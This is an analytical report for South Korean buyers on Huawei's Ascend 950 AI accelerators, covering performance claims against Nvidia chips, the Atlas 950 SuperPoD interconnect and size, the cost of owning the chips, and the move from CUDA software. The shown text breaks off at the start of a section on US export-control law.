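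Multi-token prediction can also help Huawei. The system predicts the next few tokens and the model checks them all in one pass, using arithmetic capacity that decode would otherwise leave idle. Shan and colleagues found that it works well for small batches, but that in large ones, where little capacity is idle, the extra computation outweighs the gain. For a single user, it would speed up both chips by about the same factor. With a few dozen users, the Atlas 350 still has plenty of spare arithmetic capacity and the H20 has none, so the gap would narrow.

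Huawei addresses this problem by using the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode. Even the lower-grade 950DT in the Atlas 650E has the same memory size and bandwidth as the H20 and 2.7 times its FP8 speed, so on paper it equals or beats the H20 at both stages. Huawei could defend a comparison based on that chip much more easily. But a Korean customer who bought only the 950PR, perhaps because the 950DT was late, would be using a prefill chip for both stages.

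### Why the H20 is a weak yardstick in South Korea

Nvidia deliberately made the H20 slow at arithmetic to comply with US export rules. In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. Nvidia designed substitutes that met the rules, and a year later the United States tightened the rules to cover those too. Under the new rules, a chip's score was its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. The H20's score is 296 times 8, or 2,368, just below the threshold of 2,400 at which the rules would have restricted a chip of its size.

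The score did not count memory bandwidth, so Nvidia kept the H20's memory fast. The H20 has 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but 83% of its memory bandwidth. Huawei's figure of 2.87 compares its own chip with the H20 on arithmetic speed, which Nvidia had to cut.

The H20 was still a natural yardstick in China, where for much of 2024 and 2025 it was the best Nvidia chip for large models that companies could legally buy. Even that changed several times:

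- In April 2025 Washington required a licence for the H20 too, which halted sales.
- In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from the sales.
- Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.
- In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers.

US rules let Nvidia sell its full-strength chips in South Korea, so a Korean buyer has little reason to consider an H20. Korean companies do buy the H200 and B200. In the same FP16 comparison, the Atlas 350 has 43% of the H200's performance and 19% of the B200's.

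The H200 running in FP8 is faster than the Atlas 350 running in FP4, a lower-precision format. The B200 is five to six times as fast as the Atlas 350 in both formats and has five to six times its memory bandwidth, so it would be faster at both stages of inference, with few users or many. Huawei could still compete if its cards are cheap enough, but it would have to do so on price and on how well the cards work together.

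### Independent tests

SemiAnalysis has published the most detailed outside tests of the 950PR. In October 2026 Shan and Patel tested a version with 128 GiB of memory and 28 cube cores, the units that do the matrix arithmetic. The Atlas 350 has the same number of cores but less memory. One test measured the delay per read by timing a chain of reads, each of which gave the address of the next so that the chip could not work ahead.

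The delay stayed near 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 blocks of work running at once and rose to 182 with 56. With 64 blocks it jumped to 391, as expected of a chip with 56 vector cores (the units that handle simpler arithmetic), because the extra eight blocks have to wait for a core to become free. Another test compared the delays of individual cores, which fell into two groups, one for each of the two pieces of silicon in the processor. These results support Huawei's account of how it built the chip, but a delay in nanoseconds can't be converted into a multiple of the H20's performance.

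In June, Shan and colleagues examined a timed record of DeepSeek V4 running on 16 of the 950DT chips. Huawei's software kept the chips calculating while they exchanged data, and only Huawei's and Nvidia's software worked with the model on the day DeepSeek released it. The researchers also promised to compare the 950DT with the H200 and the B200 using the same test software, which would be far more useful to a Korean buyer than H20 figures. Nobody appears to have published such a test of the 950PR against the H20.

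The June work also shows how far a chip's output can fall below what its specifications suggest. On AMD's MI355X, a rival to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, V4 at first produced only one or two tokens per second for each user. Within about a month, AMD's engineers increased the chip's total output more than a hundredfold by rewriting software, with no change in its theoretical speed.

Some users of older Ascend chips have had similar problems. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes two projects that moved from Nvidia to Ascend 910 hardware. One used a language model to grade other models' answers, and the other tested models on medical images and text. According to their specifications, 16 of the cards had ample memory and fast enough links for very large models, but both projects hit failures and hard limits caused by the chips and Huawei's software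 rather than by the particular models. Huawei may have fixed some of these problems for the 950 series.

The strongest performance claim for an Ascend 950 so far comes from MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer. In *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, Downing (2026) reported in December that MiniMax claims its M4 model generates 1,589 tokens per second on each 950DT. That is as many as rival models generate on each chip of Nvidia's GB300, a faster Blackwell system than the B200. The models differ, so M4 may simply need less computation per token. The total is also hard to interpret without the number of users. In the 40 GB example, a chip with the 950DT's bandwidth could reach it by serving 16 users at about 100 tokens per second each. The claim cannot support the 2.87 figure for the 950PR because it concerns the 950DT, whose memory is nearly three times as fast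 as the Atlas 350's.

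## How the Atlas 950 SuperPoD links its chips, and how large it is

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects its chips through UnifiedBus, a network that lets each chip access the others' memory. Huawei announced the system with up to 8,192 chips, but the machine it showed in Shanghai in July 2026 had 1,024, and a Korean buyer is unlikely to get more than that in a single system. With 1,024 chips, its peak speed is about three times that of Nvidia's GB200 rack and a little below that of the newer Vera Rubin rack. Tests of Huawei's previous system suggest that the links work well, but nobody appears to have published similar tests of a complete Atlas 950.

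### Why large models need linked chips

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB at one byte each. Seven Ascend 950DT chips with 96 GB each would just hold them, leaving no room for users' conversations. Engineers therefore have to split the model across chips, and how they split it determines how much data the chips must send each other.

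Tensor parallelism cuts each layer into slices and gives each chip its own slice to work on. A layer is one stage of the model's calculation, and R1 has 61 of them. All the chips must combine their results before any of them can start the next layer, which creates a burst of traffic at every layer. Putting whole layers on different chips creates much less traffic, because each chip only passes its result to the next. But it doesn't produce any single token faster, since the token still has to go through all the layers in turn.

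R1 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which creates another kind of traffic. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model picks eight of them for each token, plus one that every token uses. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters. The experts sit on different chips, so at each of these layers the system must send every token to the chips that hold its experts (dispatch), then collect the results and add them up (combine).

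Suppose a group of chips spends 100 microseconds calculating a layer and 50 exchanging results. With four times as many chips, the calculation takes 25 microseconds, but if the exchange still takes 50, the layer takes 75 instead of 150. The customer pays for four times as many chips but gets only twice the speed, and each chip is idle two-thirds of the time. If the exchange took only 5 microseconds, quadrupling the chips would make the layer 3.5 times as fast.

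This is why *SURMA* (2026), a paper on communication between linked GPUs, says that all the chips sharing a set of experts must be in one SuperPoD. That slightly overstates the requirement, since DeepSeek served R1 on groups of 144 Nvidia H800 chips spread over 18 servers, with a much slower network between the servers than inside them. DeepSeek's engineers did have to arrange the calculations carefully to hide the delays.

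### How UnifiedBus connects the chips

Huawei began work on UnifiedBus, called Lingqu in Chinese, in 2019. Xu said in the 2025 keynote that Huawei could not get chips made with the most advanced manufacturing processes, so it concentrated on linking larger numbers of chips.

The basic unit of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD is a cabinet with 64 Ascend chips and 16 general-purpose processors. 陶 (2026) reports in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* that the circuit boards plug directly into each other at right angles, and that signals inside the cabinet travel electrically. Copper is fast and reliable but works only over short distances, and Xu put its limit at two neighbouring cabinets.

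Signals travel between cabinets as light through glass fibre. Huawei says its optical links work over more than 200 metres, enough to cross a large computer hall. Optical links fail more often than copper ones, so Huawei added equipment that detects a fault within about 100 nanoseconds and moves the traffic to another path. Xu said this and other changes made the links 100 times more reliable, which is Huawei's own figure.

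Programs use the UnifiedBus network through shared memory addresses, so a chip can read or write memory in another cabinet much as it would its own. On an ordinary network, one computer packs up data and sends it, and another unpacks it and copies it to where it belongs.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured one benefit of this on Huawei's previous system. The system kept the key-value caches of earlier prompts in a pool of memory that all the chips could read. When half of a prompt had appeared before, the first token arrived 34% sooner. The system also processed prompts up to 1.5 times as fast when it fetched the caches over UnifiedBus instead of the ordinary data-centre network. This would help a company whose employees keep asking questions about the same long documents.

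Each Ascend 950 chip has 2 TB/s of bandwidth to the rest of the machine, 2.5 times as much as the 910C. The figure probably counts both directions, because the 910C can send 392 GB/s and receive the same amount. That would give the 950 about 1 TB/s each way, slightly more than a GB200 chip's 0.9 TB/s and a little over half the 1.8 TB/s that *SURMA* gives for Vera Rubin. At 1 TB/s, the connection would be only a quarter of the speed at which a 950DT reads its own memory, so programmers would still have to think about where they put their data.

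Huawei's figures for delay are harder to compare, because Xu did not say in 2025 whether his figure of 2.1 microseconds was for one way or a round trip. Huawei gave a round trip of 3 microseconds for the machine in Shanghai. Further large improvements are unlikely, because light takes about 1 microsecond to travel through 200 metres of fibre.

Switching to another optical path does not help when a chip fails. 陶 cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1, which used about 16,000 Nvidia GPUs and was interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At that rate, 8,192 chips would have about four interruptions a day, and 1,024 chips would have about one every two days.

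### 8,192 chips or 1,024?

The full system that Xu described in 2025 has 160 cabinets and covers 1,000 square metres. 128 of the cabinets hold 64 chips each, and the other 32 hold communications equipment. Xu said the system has a total speed of 8 exaflops in FP8 (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops) and 16 in FP4, with 1,152 TB of memory.

Huawei first showed a working Atlas 950 SuperPoD in China at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. It had 16 compute cabinets and 1,024 chips, with 1 exaflop in FP8, 2 exaflops in FP4 and a 256 TB memory space, according to ifeng's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026). The article gives the maximum as 8,192 chips.

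Both sets of speeds come to about 0.98 petaflops per chip in FP8, so the Shanghai machine was an eighth the size of the announced one. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) combines the smaller machine's speed, 2 exaflops in FP4, with the larger design's maximum of 8,192 chips, which would give each chip an eighth of its real speed. The totals are too rounded to show which grade of chip Huawei used, because 1,024 of the slower 950DT chips from the Atlas 650E server would reach 0.82 exaflops, which also rounds to 1.

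The memory figures, however, work out to different amounts per chip. The full system's 1,152 TB is 144 GB per chip, which is what Huawei planned for the 950DT. But 256 TB across 1,024 chips is 256 GB each, far more than any Ascend 950 carries.

The 256 TB figure is probably the amount of memory the system can address, not the amount installed. ifeng calls it a unified address space, and 256 TB is exactly what a 48-bit address can cover. Huawei (2026) also gives 256 TB for the memory pool of the TaiShan 950, a different system built from general-purpose processors. The accelerators in Shanghai probably had between 96 and 144 TB of their own memory, depending on the grade. A buyer who took 256 TB to mean fast accelerator memory would overestimate that memory by at least three-quarters.

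Xinhua reported a lower maximum of 1,024 chips in September, possibly because it mistook the size of the exhibited machine for the limit. Two weeks later, ChinaTechNews still gave the maximum as 8,192, though the system it described for a conference in Jinan also had 1,024.

Xinhua's figure is more believable because Huawei also shrank the Atlas 960. In 2025 Xu planned that system with 15,488 chips and 30 exaflops in FP8. The version that Huawei launched in September 2026, the Atlas 960E, has at most 4,096 chips and 8 exaflops. Its chips are as fast as planned, at about 2 petaflops each, but the SuperPoD is about a quarter of the planned size. Huawei may have scaled back the Atlas 950 in the same way.

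Most likely, the design allows 8,192 chips and 1,024 is the most Huawei has so far supplied as one machine. Huawei does not appear to have explained the difference. A customer who wants more chips can connect several SuperPoDs into what Huawei calls a SuperCluster. Eight SuperPoDs of 1,024 chips would also make 8,192, but chips in different SuperPoDs would exchange data more slowly than chips in the same one.

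### What a Korean buyer could be offered

Huawei sells Ascend 950 hardware in much smaller units, and most Korean organisations would probably start with one of these:

- **Atlas 350 cards.** A customer can use single 950PR cards or, according to Developing Telecoms, a trade news site, link up to four.
- **Atlas 650E.** This is the server with eight 950DT chips.
- **Atlas 850E.** This is a small SuperPoD that works in an ordinary air-cooled computer room. ifeng reports that it supports commercial installations of up to 96 cards.
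- **Atlas 950.** This comes in cabinets of 64 chips and needs liquid cooling, which many existing data centres lack.

Reports also differ on the size of the Atlas 850E. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* (March 2026) gives a range of eight to 1,024 chips. By July, the figure for commercial installations was 96 chips. As with the Atlas 950, a Korean buyer should ask for the largest system another customer is already running.

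李 (2026), in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒*, reports a market rumour, not officially confirmed, that a South Korean cloud provider had ordered a first batch of 2,000 Ascend 950 chips. If the rumour is true, the order would be enough for about two machines of the size shown in Shanghai, or for 250 eight-chip servers, but would fill less than a quarter of an 8,192-chip SuperPoD.

Few Korean customers would need 8,192 closely linked chips. When Zuo and colleagues served R1, their largest group used 160 chips to generate answers, and each group that read prompts used 16. They also simulated future demand from records of real jobs on Huawei's systems, in which the average group that had to stay together was about 10 chips. Larger SuperPoDs still helped because jobs of different sizes fit into them more easily. At that average group size, a 384-chip system kept over 94% of its chips allocated, compared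 with less than 91% for a 224-chip system.

Developers who train the largest models would have more use for a full-size system, but they may also prefer to wait for the next generation. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, instead of at the end of that year as originally planned. The Atlas 960E converts electrical signals to light a few centimetres from the chip, which replaces tens of thousands of optical modules with 5,500 larger units. Huawei says this doubles the time the system runs without a fault. A Korean company that ordered an Atlas 950 in December 2026 could see its successor on sale in China within months.

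### Can numbers make up for weaker chips?

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Chinese state media in June 2025 that the company's chips were a generation behind American ones (Gordon, 2025, *Huawei reveals plans for new Ascend AI chips and superclusters*). Using more Huawei chips helps only if the links between them are good enough that little of the extra capacity is wasted.

The best public evidence on how Huawei links its chips comes from its CloudMatrix384 system, which has 12 cabinets of 910C chips and four cabinets of switches that connect them. Chips in different servers can exchange data almost as fast as chips in the same server. Zuo and colleagues, who work for Huawei and for SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs AI models for customers, found that communicating between servers rather than within one reduced bandwidth by less than 3% and added less than 1 microsecond of delay.

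They ran R1 on 256 of the chips and compared the results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 and H800 (a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China). In prefill, each Huawei chip processed 5,655 tokens per second, compared with 6,288 for an H100. The paper's summary gives 6,688 for the Huawei chip, but that projection assumes the work is spread perfectly evenly among the experts. In decode, each Huawei chip generated 1,943 tokens per second, with a delay for each user of just under 50 milliseconds per token. The H100 generated 2,172 with a slightly longer delay, and the two published figures for the H800 were 1,850 and 2,325.

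So a 910C did about 90% of the work of an H100 in both stages, with only about 76% of the H100's peak arithmetic speed. The paper presents this as a sign of greater efficiency. The result is less impressive for decode, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth. The 910C has 3.2 TB/s and the H100 has 3.35 TB/s, so the two chips should perform similarly there.

CloudMatrix384's network exchanged tokens faster than that of Nvidia's H800 servers. In groups of 256 chips, counting each half of a 910C as one chip, dispatch and combine together took about 300 microseconds per layer on CloudMatrix384 and 550 on the H800 servers. R1 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers, so the chips would spend about 17 milliseconds exchanging tokens on each pass through the model, compared with 32 on Nvidia's servers. Engineers can hide part of this delay by running calculations for one batch of users while another batch's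 tokens are in transit.

Huawei (2025) goes further, claiming that useful computing power grows in proportion to the number of chips. The measurements support this only in part. As the group grew from 8 to 256, dispatch took 31% longer and its bandwidth fell by about a quarter. Zuo and colleagues call this a bottleneck they still have to fix. The loss is modest for a 32-fold increase, but it is weak evidence about groups of thousands.

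Generating text faster for each user also reduces a chip's total output. When the researchers required a token for each user every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50, each chip's output fell from 1,943 tokens per second to 538, because it could serve only 8 users at once instead of 96. A customer who wanted the faster responses would need more than three times as many chips for the same total output.

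The performance gains Huawei forecasts for the Atlas 950 come almost entirely from using more chips. Xu said that a full system would generate 19.6 million tokens per second, 26.5 times as many as the 384-chip system. But it has 21 times as many chips, so each would generate only about 24% more tokens than before, even with FP4. For training, Xu forecast 17 times the output, which means that each new chip would do about 20% less than an old one. These forecasts don't show that the machine would work badly, but a Korean buyer with 1,024 chips should divide Huawei's headline figures by at least eight.

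The inference forecast comes to about 2,400 tokens per second per chip. MiniMax claims 1,589 on the 950DT, a third less, though for a different model. Most published research on whole SuperPoDs still concerns the older CloudMatrix384. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for example, describes further training of DeepSeek's V4 models on that system. For this work, the team rewrote and merged many of the small programs that run on the chips.

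There is reason for caution about the CloudMatrix384 results too, because Huawei's own engineers tuned the software for one model on one machine. Many customers would instead use vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, through a separate add-on for Ascend. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* found that the add-on supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and that the supported features vary from version to version.

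### Compared with Nvidia's racks

Nvidia's H100 and H800 servers link only eight chips closely, which gave CloudMatrix384 an advantage. Nvidia has since closed much of that gap with its GB200 NVL72 rack, which links 72 Blackwell chips and connects each one directly to all 18 of the rack's switches. Seventy-two chips are enough to spread out the experts of a model like R1 without using the slower network between racks.

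According to the figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), CloudMatrix384 has 1.4 times the GB200 rack's peak FP16 speed but 3.6 times its memory. Xu's figure of 300 petaflops for CloudMatrix384 would raise the speed ratio to about 1.9.

Xu compared the Atlas 950 with a newer rival, the Vera Rubin rack that Nvidia planned for the second half of 2026. He said the full SuperPoD would have 56.8 times as many chips and 6.7 times the computing power. The chip ratio counts each Nvidia processor twice because it contains two large pieces of silicon. If each processor is counted once, the ratio is 114 to 1, so one Nvidia processor would do the arithmetic of about 17 Ascend chips.

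The table gives peak speeds in exaflops, and the memory column covers only the fast memory beside the accelerators.

| System | Chips | FP8 | FP4 | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950, announced maximum | 8,192 | 8 | 16 | 1,152 TB |
| Atlas 950, as shown in Shanghai | 1,024 | 1 | 2 | 96 to 144 TB |
| Atlas 960E, maximum | 4,096 | 8 | 16 | about 1,000 TB |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 14 TB |
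| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 21 TB |

Xu's comparison holds only for the full-size SuperPoD. The machine in Shanghai, with 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, has about 84% of the FP8 speed of a single Vera Rubin rack and 56% of its FP4 speed. It is about three times as fast as a GB200 rack but has 14 times as many chips. Using more chips can therefore make up for weaker ones, but matching Nvidia's newest rack takes more than 1,024 Ascend chips.

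Huawei's clearest advantage is memory. Even with the lower grade of chip, the Shanghai machine has more than four times as much memory as the Vera Rubin rack, which would help a customer run a very large model or keep thousands of long conversations open at once. But Nvidia is also enlarging its systems. *SURMA* gives a target of 576 linked GPUs for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra generation, each with twice the bandwidth of Vera Rubin.

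These totals are the chips' theoretical maximum speeds. The useful output would depend on the model, the software and the delay that users accept, and nobody appears to have run the same model under the same conditions on an Atlas 950 and either Nvidia rack. A Korean buyer could ask Huawei for such a test on 64 or 96 chips, which is closer to the number most buyers would order. Whether 14 Ascend chips for each Nvidia chip is a good deal also depends on their price and electricity use.

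## Whether the system would be cheaper to buy and run

An Ascend system would probably be cheaper to own than an Nvidia one in South Korea only if Huawei charged about a quarter of Nvidia's price per chip, or less. A customer needs two to three of Huawei's best available chips to replace one Nvidia B200, and has to power, cool and house all of them. Moving software to the new chips adds to the cost, especially for small customers. Huawei has not published a Korean price.

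### What "a quarter of the cost" means

Huawei reportedly claims 2.87 times the H20's inference performance at about a quarter of the cost, which would be about 11.5 times the performance for the same money. The English reports don't define "cost", but Tom's Hardware takes it to mean the price of the chip. That is the most likely meaning, since running costs depend on each customer's electricity price and workload.

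Chinese prices do not support the claim that the 950PR costs a quarter as much as the H20. The 950PR cost between 50,000 and 70,000 yuan (about $7,500 to $10,500) in March 2026, according to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026). Reuters reported in May 2024 that Chinese distributors were selling the H20 for about 100,000 yuan. At those prices, the 950PR costs 50 to 70% as much as the H20. It would cost a quarter as much only if the H20 sold for at least 200,000 yuan. Shortages may have raised the H20's price since 2024, and Huawei may offer Korean customers a discount, so a buyer should ask which two prices Huawei compared.

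At the reported prices, the advantage falls from 11.5 times to between 4 and 6 times. It applies only to arithmetic, because the 2.87 figure appears to be a ratio of arithmetic speeds. For the same money, the 950PR provides 50 to 70% as much memory bandwidth as the H20, so a customer who mostly generates long answers for a few users would get better value from the H20.

Korean companies can buy Nvidia's B200 instead. Jensen Huang said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Matching one B200's FP4 speed takes almost six Atlas 350 cards, which would cost $43,000 to $61,000 at the Chinese price of the 950PR. Nvidia's prices may well have risen since, but Huawei would still need to sell the 950PR for less in Korea than in China to have a convincing price advantage.

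### What the chips earn for DeepSeek

DeepSeek provides the best evidence of what an Ascend 950 is worth to its owner. On 1 December 2026, the company released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on 950DT chips. The system already handles substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Half of requests receive their first token within 277 milliseconds, and each user then gets about 138 tokens per second.

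DeepSeek calculated that each 950DT brings in 117.9 yuan an hour, compared with 318.1 yuan for a competing chip that it did not name. 赵 (2026) infers in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* that the competing chip is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepSeek's software lists Blackwell and the Ascend 950 as supported hardware.

The Ascend chip therefore earns 37.1% as much as its rival. 大G看科技 (2026) concludes in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* that Ascend pays off if its total cost per chip is below 37.1% of the rival's. 中财网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾代码 国产算力迈入经济性时代* (2026) mistakenly calls the 117.9 yuan in hourly revenue a cost, which makes Ascend's much lower output look like an equally large saving.

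DeepSeek's figures cover two hours of running one model on one type of machine. They assume that the chips are 80% busy, and 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) notes that they also assume customers pay off-peak prices. DeepSeek had already processed 97.2% of the input text, so the system could reuse stored results. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives each chip's reading speed as 26,030 tokens per second without stored text and 929,600 with it. The second number is the first divided by 2.8%, the share of text that was new. The first number is more suitable for planning at a Korean company whose users seldom send the same text again.

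DeepSeek also published charts that compare the 950DT with the B200 at generating text, using 64 chips of each kind and the same settings. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* read these values off them:

| Users per chip | 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | 950DT as share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
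| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With 8 users per chip, both chips are lightly loaded and good software can hide most of the difference between them, but the B200's faster memory and arithmetic matter much more with 256. 钛媒体 infers that DeepSeek runs about 64 users per chip, because at that load the 950DT gives each user about 130 tokens per second, close to the live figure of 138. The 950DT processes prompts at about 37% of the B200's speed at any load.

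These results are much better for Huawei than the specifications suggest. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimated that 4.5 to 5.1 950-series chips equal one Blackwell chip. Based on DeepSeek's overall revenue figures, the number is 2.7.

Rents in China also favour Ascend. 中财网 puts the monthly rent of a 950DT machine at 90,000 yuan and that of a B200 machine at 335,000. If both machines hold the same number of chips, a company that rents Ascend gets 37% of the B200's revenue for 27% of its rent, or 38% more revenue per yuan of rent. But the same article wrongly presents revenue as cost. US export controls also make the B200 scarce in China, so its rent there is probably a poor guide to rents in Korea, where Nvidia can sell it freely.

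Huawei's first 950DT cluster for foreign clients, in southern China, cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million), according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Without the number of chips, the price per chip can't be calculated. A Korean company could still rent Ascend 950 capacity from Huawei's cloud service and measure its own workload before buying.

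### Electricity and cooling

Neither Huawei nor an outside tester appears to have published the power use of a complete Atlas 950 under load. The closest available figure is for the older CloudMatrix384, which SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 to use 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's GB200 rack. By that estimate, Huawei's system used 3.9 times the power for about 1.7 times the speed, or 2.3 times the energy per calculation.

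Shan and Patel recorded an Ascend 950PR drawing 203 watts while running no programs. At Korean industrial rates, that idle chip would use about 320,000 won of electricity a year. The reading does not show the chip's maximum power draw, which determines how much power and cooling a customer must install.

Shan and colleagues put the power draw of an Nvidia B200 at about 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server and of data centre overheads such as cooling. This is roughly twice what the chip draws by itself.

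An air-cooled computer room would also need building work before it could take a liquid-cooled Atlas 950.

### A five-year example

Suppose a Korean internet company is choosing between B200s and 950DTs for a service like DeepSeek's. The example rests on these assumptions:

- **Price.** A B200 costs 75 million won (about $52,000) with its share of the server and network. A 950DT costs a quarter of that.
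- **Power.** A B200 draws 2.17 kilowatts, with everything included. A 950DT draws 1.75, which is the CloudMatrix384 estimate per chip plus a fifth for cooling and losses.
- **Electricity.** The company pays 180 won per kilowatt-hour. KEPCO, the state-controlled power company, set an average of about 183 won for large industrial customers in October 2024.
- **Building.** Each kilowatt of data-centre capacity costs 15 million won to build and lasts 20 years.

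The table shows the cost of one chip over five years of continuous use, in millions of won.

| Cost | B200 | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, with its share of server and network | 75.0 | 18.8 |
| Electricity, including cooling | 17.1 | 13.8 |
| Share of the building | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| Total | 100.2 | 39.1 |

The 950DT costs 25% as much as the B200 to buy but 39% as much to own, because it uses almost as much electricity. On DeepSeek's workload, the two would cost the same per unit of output if the 950DT cost 37.1% as much to own, so the Ascend system would cost about 5% more.

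Replacing 64 Nvidia B200s would take about 173 Ascend 950DTs. The Nvidia system would draw 139 kilowatts and cost about 219 million won a year in electricity, while the Ascend system would draw 303 kilowatts and cost about 477 million won. Huawei's price advantage disappears when its system draws about twice as much power as Nvidia's for the same output, and here it would draw 2.2 times as much. For Huawei's claim that it matches Nvidia's power efficiency to hold for this workload, each 950DT could draw only about 0.8 kilowatts, including cooling and networking.

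Which system is cheaper depends heavily on how the company uses the chips. If it mostly generates text, with 64 users per chip, 136 of the 950DTs could replace the 64 B200s and save 17%. With 256 users per chip, the Ascend system would cost 9% more than Nvidia's. If Huawei charged half of Nvidia's price instead of a quarter, its system would be more expensive in both cases.

The table leaves out maintenance, staff, software and any legal costs. In the favourable case, the company saves about 1.1 billion won over five years, enough to employ one engineer for about seven years at 150 million won a year. A company replacing only eight B200s would save less than that engineer's annual pay. Converting a program takes about the same work however many chips run it, so Ascend makes most financial sense for large customers, although Huawei also plans to sell single chips.

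### Moving software from CUDA to CANN

Programs compiled for CUDA do not run on Ascend chips, but most AI developers don't write CUDA code themselves. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls ready-made programs, known as kernels, to carry out each operation. Huawei supplies an add-on that makes PyTorch call CANN's kernels instead. For a common model, an engineer may only have to install Huawei's versions of a few libraries and change the name of the device in the code.

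Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is making its CANN software more compatible with CUDA so that developers can switch more easily. This is more plausible than TrendForce's report that Huawei improved compatibility through its networking technology, because a faster network does not make CUDA programs run on Huawei's chips.

The work becomes harder when a model needs an operation that CANN lacks or uses a kernel written specially for Nvidia chips. The engineer can run that step on slower, general-purpose code or write a new kernel. On the Ascend 950, the matrix cores and the vector cores can each run their own code, as Shan and colleagues explain. A programmer has to divide the work between them and keep both busy, so a direct translation of a CUDA kernel may run correctly but slowly. AMD's engineers achieved almost all of their hundredfold gain with DeepSeek V4 by replacing slow general-purpose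 code.

A converted program can also give wrong answers without crashing. Shan and colleagues describe how Nvidia's own software assumed that one of the model's dimensions was 4,096, when in V4 Pro it was 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that caught the mismatch, and for more than a week the software's default settings produced corrupted output. A company moving to Ascend would have to compare the model's results on both kinds of chip before letting customers use it, and it would have fewer other users to warn it of faults.

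DeepSeek has shown that a skilled team can do all this. In September 2026 it released Ascend versions of its basic programming tools, each corresponding to one it uses on Nvidia chips. 송 (2026) pointed out in *딥시크, 화웨이 어센드용 오픈소스 도구로 쿠다 장벽 겨냥…엔비디아 성능 비교는 빠졌다* that the release had no speed comparison with Nvidia, but the December figures largely provide one.

赵 reports that by late November, DeepSeek's kernel for attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) used 98.5% of the Ascend chip's arithmetic capacity when reading prompts. The equivalent kernel on Nvidia's B200 reaches 1,350 trillion operations per second, about 60% of that chip's 16-bit peak. Better software could therefore speed up this step only slightly on Ascend, but has more room to do so on the B200.

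Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software ecosystem mature, but argue that neither Huawei nor DeepSeek could have built it alone. Huawei provided the chips and the underlying software, and DeepSeek provided the models and much of the engineering. A Korean company that wants to run V4.1 Flash can now use the resulting software for free, although 钛媒体 notes that the public version is up to 5% slower than DeepSeek's own. A company with its own Korean-language model of a different design would have to do more of the work itself.

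Users' complaints mostly concern older Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that developers found the software unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei sent engineers to large customers to help convert their programs. In August 2025 the newspaper reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and gone back to Nvidia for training. The live service that DeepSeek now runs on the 950DT only involves inference, so it does not show whether those training problems have been fixed. 赵 cites reports that DeepSeek will train its next model on the following generation of Ascend chips, which would be a much harder test than inference.

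Engineers who know CUDA are also far easier to hire. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* describes the lack of a comparable developer community as a particular weakness of Huawei's chips. Huawei's Korean distributors have begun technical training, but a customer may not get the on-site help Huawei gave DeepSeek. It would be sensible to have Huawei convert one real program and to write continued support into the contract before ordering a large system.

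## Whether using Ascend chips in South Korea would break US law

Buying or using Ascend 950 chips in South Korea would probably break US export rules as BIS, the American export-control agency, reads them. Its reasoning about older Ascend chips covers any Chinese chip above a certain speed, and the 950 is well above it, though BIS does not appear to have named the 950. A Korean company could dispute parts of that reasoning, but BIS can cut it off from American technology. There seems to be no public case in which BIS has penalised anyone for buying or using an Ascend chip.

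### What BIS told companies in May 2025

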